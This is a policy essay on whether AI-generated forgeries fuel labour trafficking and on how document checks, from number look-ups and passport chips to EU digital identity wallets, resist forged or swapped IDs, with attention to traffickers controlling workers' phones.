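One view is that cheap forgery will bring more people into trafficking. A recruiter who once needed a forger for each visa can now make one for each person who answers his advertisement. He can add a contract, an approval letter and a company identity card, all in the worker's name. People who would have ignored a promise without documents may believe a full set of papers, and some of them will be from communities that traffickers couldn't reach before.

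The other view is that papers were never the main obstacle for traffickers. Recruiters already deceive people with advertisements, and governments issue genuine visas or let people in without one. Once workers arrive, traffickers keep them from leaving by seizing their passports and holding them in debt. On this view, an AI-made permit slightly eases a step that traffickers could already manage.

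Smugglers' prices support the second view, at least for crossing borders. Europol's *EMSC 9th annual report 2025* (2025) gives examples for 2024, which Gript sets out by type. A counterfeit passport cost €1,000 to €5,000, and a genuine passport belonging to someone who looked like the traveller cost €1,000 to €3,000. OnlyFake had been selling pictures of passports for about $15. Customers who paid more than 60 times as much presumably needed a booklet they could hand to an officer. The examples predate the image models of 2025, but a better picture still wouldn't provide a physical booklet.

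Raids since then have continued to find workshops, so physical forgery has continued despite the availability of $15 AI-made images. CEPOL's *EMPACT 2025 results*, a summary of joint European police operations, describes a smuggling network with four forgery laboratories and 4,831 travel and identity documents. In May 2026, police in Alicante found about 800 forged European identity documents in a rented flat, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol dismantles migrant smuggling workshop forging EU IDs in Spain* (2026). Both cases involve smuggling, and police searching buildings are more likely to find printers than deleted image files. Forgers may also use image models to design what they print.

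The price of forged papers is a poor guide to their use in recruitment, because a recruiter needs only a picture to show the worker, and pictures were already cheap before image models improved. The range of available forgeries has changed, though. If image models can draw work permits that template sellers didn't offer, more recruits could plausibly receive convincing papers. No study has tested whether job-seekers are more likely to accept an offer when it comes with a visa, or whether they notice the flaws in an AI-made one.

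AI could also reduce trafficking for scam work. According to the 2024 brief, scam bosses might automate conversations with their targets, in which case they would need fewer captives to type messages. Traffickers might then send any extra recruits brought in on forged permits to farms, factories or brothels, where software can't do the work.

The present evidence favours the second view for movement across borders, where traffickers have easier options and an image of a document usually fails. For recruitment, the question is open. In 2024 the OSCE and the Bali Process RSO asked hotlines and front-line charities to record suspected uses of AI. Such records could help answer the question if caseworkers also kept the file the recruiter sent. A worker's description of a permit can't show how it was made, but the original image may carry a mark of origin or traces that an examiner can recognise.

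## From photographed papers to signed credentials

Few employers or ticket inspectors will ever examine an image file for such traces. They don't need to if they check the document with the issuing state or verify the state's signature on the data, rather than accepting a picture as proof. Belgium has offered a public tool for checking documents with the state since 2008, but its railway has only recently begun to use it.

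### The Belgian portrait swaps

A Belgian man whom the broadcaster VRT calls Hugo has received dozens of fines for travelling without a ticket, although he wasn't on the buses and trains involved. According to The Brussels Times' *AI-modified Belgian ID photos driving huge rise in identity fraud*, somebody secretly photographed his identity card, and a fare-dodger then showed inspectors a digital copy. The authorities presume that the cardholder committed the offence, so Hugo now wears a GPS tracker to prove where he was.

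AI tools make it easy for a fare-dodger who looks nothing like the cardholder to replace the portrait in a picture of the card. Biometric Update's *Belgians warned of vulnerability to fake IDs from AI, digital copies* describes the swaps as unsophisticated. They worked because many inspectors and online services accepted a picture of the card on a phone.

Both articles report over 10,000 victims of AI-driven fraud in a year, based on a police count of 10,417 cases. That is probably too high, because the Brussels Times' *Nearly 3,500 suspected identity fraud cases detected in Belgium in 2025* (2026) reports more than 10,000 police complaints about identity fraud in general. The two counts are likely the same, in which case the total includes frauds with no altered portrait. Nobody has published the number of portrait swaps.

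Scans that people upload also give forgers pictures to alter. The Dutch government's identity-fraud centre received 3,373 reports of fraud linked to such scans in 2025, up from 2,208 the year before, according to DutchNews' *Online ID scans drive sharp rise in fraud reports* (2026). Dutch employers may still keep a full copy of a worker's identity document, according to Consumentenbond's *Identiteitsfraude voorkomen*, so a thief who breaks into an employer's files could take every copy at once.

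The Belgian tool is Checkdoc, a website where users enter a document's number to check whether the document has a recorded problem, such as a report of theft. The interior ministry opened it to any citizen or service provider through a circular in December 2008 (IBZ, 2008). Users consulted it 4.38 million times in 2025. Biometric Update reports that the railway has begun introducing it, but The Brussels Times reports that it isn't yet properly integrated. According to VRT, some transport staff accepted a fake on a phone, but another staff member rejected it in a part of the transport system where frequent misuse had led to a warning.

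Checkdoc has a serious weakness against portrait swaps, because it reports on the document's status and doesn't compare faces. Hugo never lost his card, so a check of its number would have found nothing wrong until he reported the misuse. If he cancelled the card and got one with a new number, the picture of the old card should fail the check, but only if an inspector runs it.

The Dutch railway, NS, has a stronger check. In December 2026 its security staff gained access to the driving-licence register, which holds portraits of more than 12 million people, according to NS's *Volgende stap sociale veiligheid*. An inspector can compare the passenger with the portrait in the register, which exposes a swapped photo even when the document number is valid. *NS-boa's kunnen identiteit zwartrijders makkelijker vaststellen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that staff previously had to wait for the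 police, sometimes for 30 to 40 minutes.

France's railway requires the original document. *Amende ou bon sens* (Méchin, 2026) describes a young man who was fined €170 after showing a photograph of his identity card, along with his health-insurance and student cards. The rule stops people from using altered phone pictures and doesn't require a database, but it also catches honest people who carry only a picture. Sofi's son, with the photocopies in his school backpack, would fail this check. A worker whose employer has locked away her passport may have only a photograph of it. An officer shouldn't accept that photograph as proof, but he can use the number in it to look for her record.

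### What the checker receives instead

| Method | What the checker receives | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Document-number look-up | The document's status | Copy a valid number from a real document |
| Chip reading by phone | Signed personal data and a portrait | Get the state's secret key, or clone a chip and find a reader that doesn't test for clones |
| Online permit status | The government's current record, sometimes with a portrait | Alter that record, or send the checker to an imitation website |
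| Digital identity wallet | Signed facts that the holder agrees to share | Get the issuer's secret key, or take over the holder's phone and unlock it |

To have a passport chip read remotely, the applicant first photographs the data page with a phone. The software takes the document number, birth date and expiry date from the coded lines and uses them as a password to open the chip. The applicant then holds the passport against the phone, which collects the signed data and sends it to the checking service. The service verifies the signature and compares the chip's portrait with a live picture of the applicant. It should do both on its own computers, because a fraudster can alter the software on the phone.

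The signature can't expose a cloned chip, so the passport reader also sends the chip a random number. A genuine chip answers using a secret key that never leaves it, and a clone doesn't have that key. Not every passport supports this test.

A signature also shows only what the state certified on the day it signed. If a government grants a work permit in January and cancels it in June, the January signature remains valid. An **online status service** is often better for permits because the checker sees the current record. Britain's share codes work this way. Employers have to open the official site themselves, because a link from the applicant could lead to a fake site that approves everyone.

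Some look-ups also work from abroad. The Council of the EU's *Check document numbers* lists official services by country, and its Belgian entry covers residence permits with a chip as well as passports and identity cards. A job-seeker in Nairobi who receives a picture of a Belgian residence permit could check its number before she buys a ticket. The check might expose an invented permit, but not one that uses a number copied from somebody else's permit.

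Belgium is extending document-number checks to people still waiting for a permit. On 28 September 2026 it began producing a new certificate for people who have applied for residence or international protection, replacing an orange paper. Police can use the number on each certificate to check whether the certificate is valid, expired, stolen or cancelled, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium rolls out fraud-proof registration certificates for residence applicants* (2026).

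### How a wallet shares one fact

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds signed credentials, such as an identity card or a diploma. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes "selective disclosure", which lets a holder prove she is over 18 without giving her birth date.

In a common design, the issuer combines each fact with a different random number and computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if the input changes at all. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To prove one fact, the phone sends that fact, its random number and the signed list. The checker's software recomputes the hash and looks for it in the list.

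The random numbers protect the facts that the holder withholds. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so without the random numbers a checker could hash every date and see which one matched.

The phone also uses its own secret key to sign a fresh number from the checker. A screenshot or copied file can't sign the number, so the picture that worked for Hugo's impostor would fail.

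Signed credentials can weaken privacy because checkers can recognise the same signed data when they see it again. A study for Germany's consumer federation warned that services could link a person's activity by pooling the data they receive, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* (2026). An issuer can reduce this risk by supplying many credentials and having the phone use each one only once. Online status services raise a different privacy problem because the government can record every look-up. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) asked for a British digital identity that would not contact the government when someone used it or keep a record of those uses.

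### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

EU law requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept the wallets a year later. Reports differ on which countries are ready. According to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026), an industry speaker said in October that Italy, Greece and Denmark were able to launch, six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs and Bulgaria was certain to be late. A month earlier, Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* (2026) had placed Bulgaria among the leaders, and Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* had reported that Greece was still testing privately.

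Certification is a more reliable measure than these counts, which depend partly on what each government calls ready. In November, the European Commission's public register listed no national wallet as certified, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. One industry executive expected the formalities to last until late 2027. Germany plans a limited launch on 2 January, and Sweden does not expect to launch before 2028.

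The wallets also have to work with other countries' software. At a Commission test event in late 2025, 74% of tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of tests against the Commission's reference software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). An employer who can't read an applicant's foreign wallet will probably ask her to email a scan.

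Britain has abandoned its plan to use a government-issued digital identity in right-to-work checks. Keir Starmer's government announced the scheme in September 2025, and the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) records that the government dropped it in July 2026. The checks are still mandatory, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK govt proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans* reports that work continues on a voluntary government wallet and a mobile driving licence. In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that Britain would not join the EU wallet, according to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026).

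Private identity providers will therefore probably handle most digital checks on British citizens. They may soon be able to compare more of what they receive with official records. The government has laid before Parliament a draft code for a "gateway" that would let trusted providers check information held by public authorities, according to techUK's *Digital ID, a year on* (2026).

The larger change for low-paid workers came on 1 October 2026, when Britain extended right-to-work checks beyond employees to casual workers, individual subcontractors and some people who find work through online platforms (Legal 500, *Right To Work Changes Now In Force*, 2026). A business can also be liable for an illegal worker further down its chain of contractors, so a British meat company would find it harder to blame its cleaning contractor than an American slaughterhouse might. A business also needs controls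 on substitutes to keep its legal defence, according to Mondaq's *UK Right To Work Checks* (2026). Otherwise a person with permission to work could pass the check and send somebody else.

In the United States, each state decides whether to issue mobile driving licences, so there is no national launch date. The Transportation Security Administration accepts some of them at airport checkpoints. They have limited use in hiring because an employer would still need separate proof of permission to work.

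### Genuine records of false facts

None of these systems would have stopped the visas in the Georgia farm case, because the visas were genuine and a chip, status page or wallet would have confirmed that.

An official can also sell genuine papers. A former policeman from Liège went on trial in November 2026, accused of taking money to issue more than 300 false loss certificates for vehicle papers, identity cards and driving licences, according to BRF's *Ehemaliger Polizist soll über 300 falsche Dokumente ausgestellt haben*. If the accusation is true, anyone who asked his police station about one of the certificates might have been told it was real.

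Better checks later on make enrolment, when the state first records a person's identity, a more attractive target. Once a forger gets a false name into the register, he doesn't have to deceive anyone else, because the state will issue a signed credential in that name. Some Belgian town halls now take identity photographs themselves, according to Belga's *Town halls to begin taking ID photos to combat identity fraud*, so applicants there can't submit a portrait blended from two faces. Security.NL's *Kabinet wil biometrische scan bij uitgifte identiteitsbewijs wettelijk vastleggen* (2026) reports that the Dutch government wants to write face comparison at municipal counters into law, after the privacy regulator objected that it had no explicit legal basis. Face comparison can expose somebody who applies using another person's card, but not a first-time applicant with a forged birth certificate,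 because the state has no earlier portrait to compare.

Wallets may bring back weaker checks. A draft German law would let a ministry approve new ways of verifying identity without a parliamentary vote. Biometric Update reports that a panel of experts organised by the opposition Left Party warned that this could allow identification by video. The warning comes from opponents of the government's plan, but a wallet is less reliable if its holder only had to pass a weak check to get it.

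### Who holds the phone

A trafficked worker's employer can take away her passport but not her online record. She can look up there when her permission expires, which the farm workers in the Virginia case allegedly couldn't do because their employers had taken their visas. If she escapes without any documents, an officer can still find her record.

But whoever controls her phone and login can control the record. If a recruiter offers to set up the account and enters his own phone number, the login codes go to him. He can then show her status to an employer, let a renewal deadline pass, or change the password if she leaves. If the wallet opens with her face, he can hold the phone up to her.

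According to Mediafax, wallet users should get a page listing everyone who has seen their data. This feature is meant to protect privacy, but a trafficker who reads a worker's page might learn that she has shown her identity to a shelter.

The US law on seized papers, section 1592, may not cover taking a worker's phone or password, because it mentions neither. Prosecutors could argue that a phone with a digital licence on it contains government identification, which the section does protect. That argument is weaker if the trafficker took only a password. Labour inspectors who ask whether workers can get their passports back should also ask whether anyone else knows the workers' passwords.

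A worker can escape this control only if she can recover her identity without the person who took it. Belgium's procedure for physical cards is a useful model. According to IBZ's *Loss or theft of identity cards or passports*, she calls the DOC STOP telephone service to block the card, then collects a temporary certificate from the town hall or local police. She doesn't need the old card or her employer's help. But a foreigner who has lost her electronic card must file a police report, which may deter someone whose trafficker has taught her to fear the police. The certificate also isn't valid abroad, so she can't use it to fly home.

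A wallet or permit account needs a similar procedure. Staff at a public counter could compare her face with the stored portrait, disconnect the old phone and register a new one. A reset code sent to the old number would go to the trafficker. A charity or consulate could help her reach the counter, but letting too many people reset accounts would give fraudsters more people to bribe.

### People without a phone or a status

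Some people with the right to work have no smartphone or share one with a relative. Legal 500 notes that EU law makes the wallet voluntary and bars services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Britain had promised physical alternatives under its abandoned scheme. Big Brother Watch argued that promises were not enough because, without a legal right to use other forms of proof, a voluntary scheme could become mandatory by stealth.

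Small price differences can have that effect. Until October 2025, Belgium's railway charged €102 for a paper ten-journey pass and €99 for the same pass in its app. It has since made the prices equal but still sells one subscription only in the app, according to The Brussels Times' *Watchdogs drop their lawsuit against the SNCB* (2026). An employer could do something similar by hiring wallet users in minutes and making everyone else wait a week. An in-person route would have to be about as quick. Staff would also have to look up the applicant's record, because forged cards could again pass if staff only glanced at them.

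A counter can't help someone without permission to work. As honest employers check more carefully, she has fewer places to work, and the employers who will still take her are more likely to pay her badly and threaten to report her. Britain's October rules may push some people towards these employers by closing off casual and platform work. The rules also give large companies a reason to check who cleans their buildings, which could expose an exploitative subcontractor. Which effect is larger depends heavily on what happens to the workers inspectors find. If a victim can quickly get temporary permission to work, the next employer's check will confirm that she may take the job. Sofi's wait for a visa suggests that getting permission can take years.
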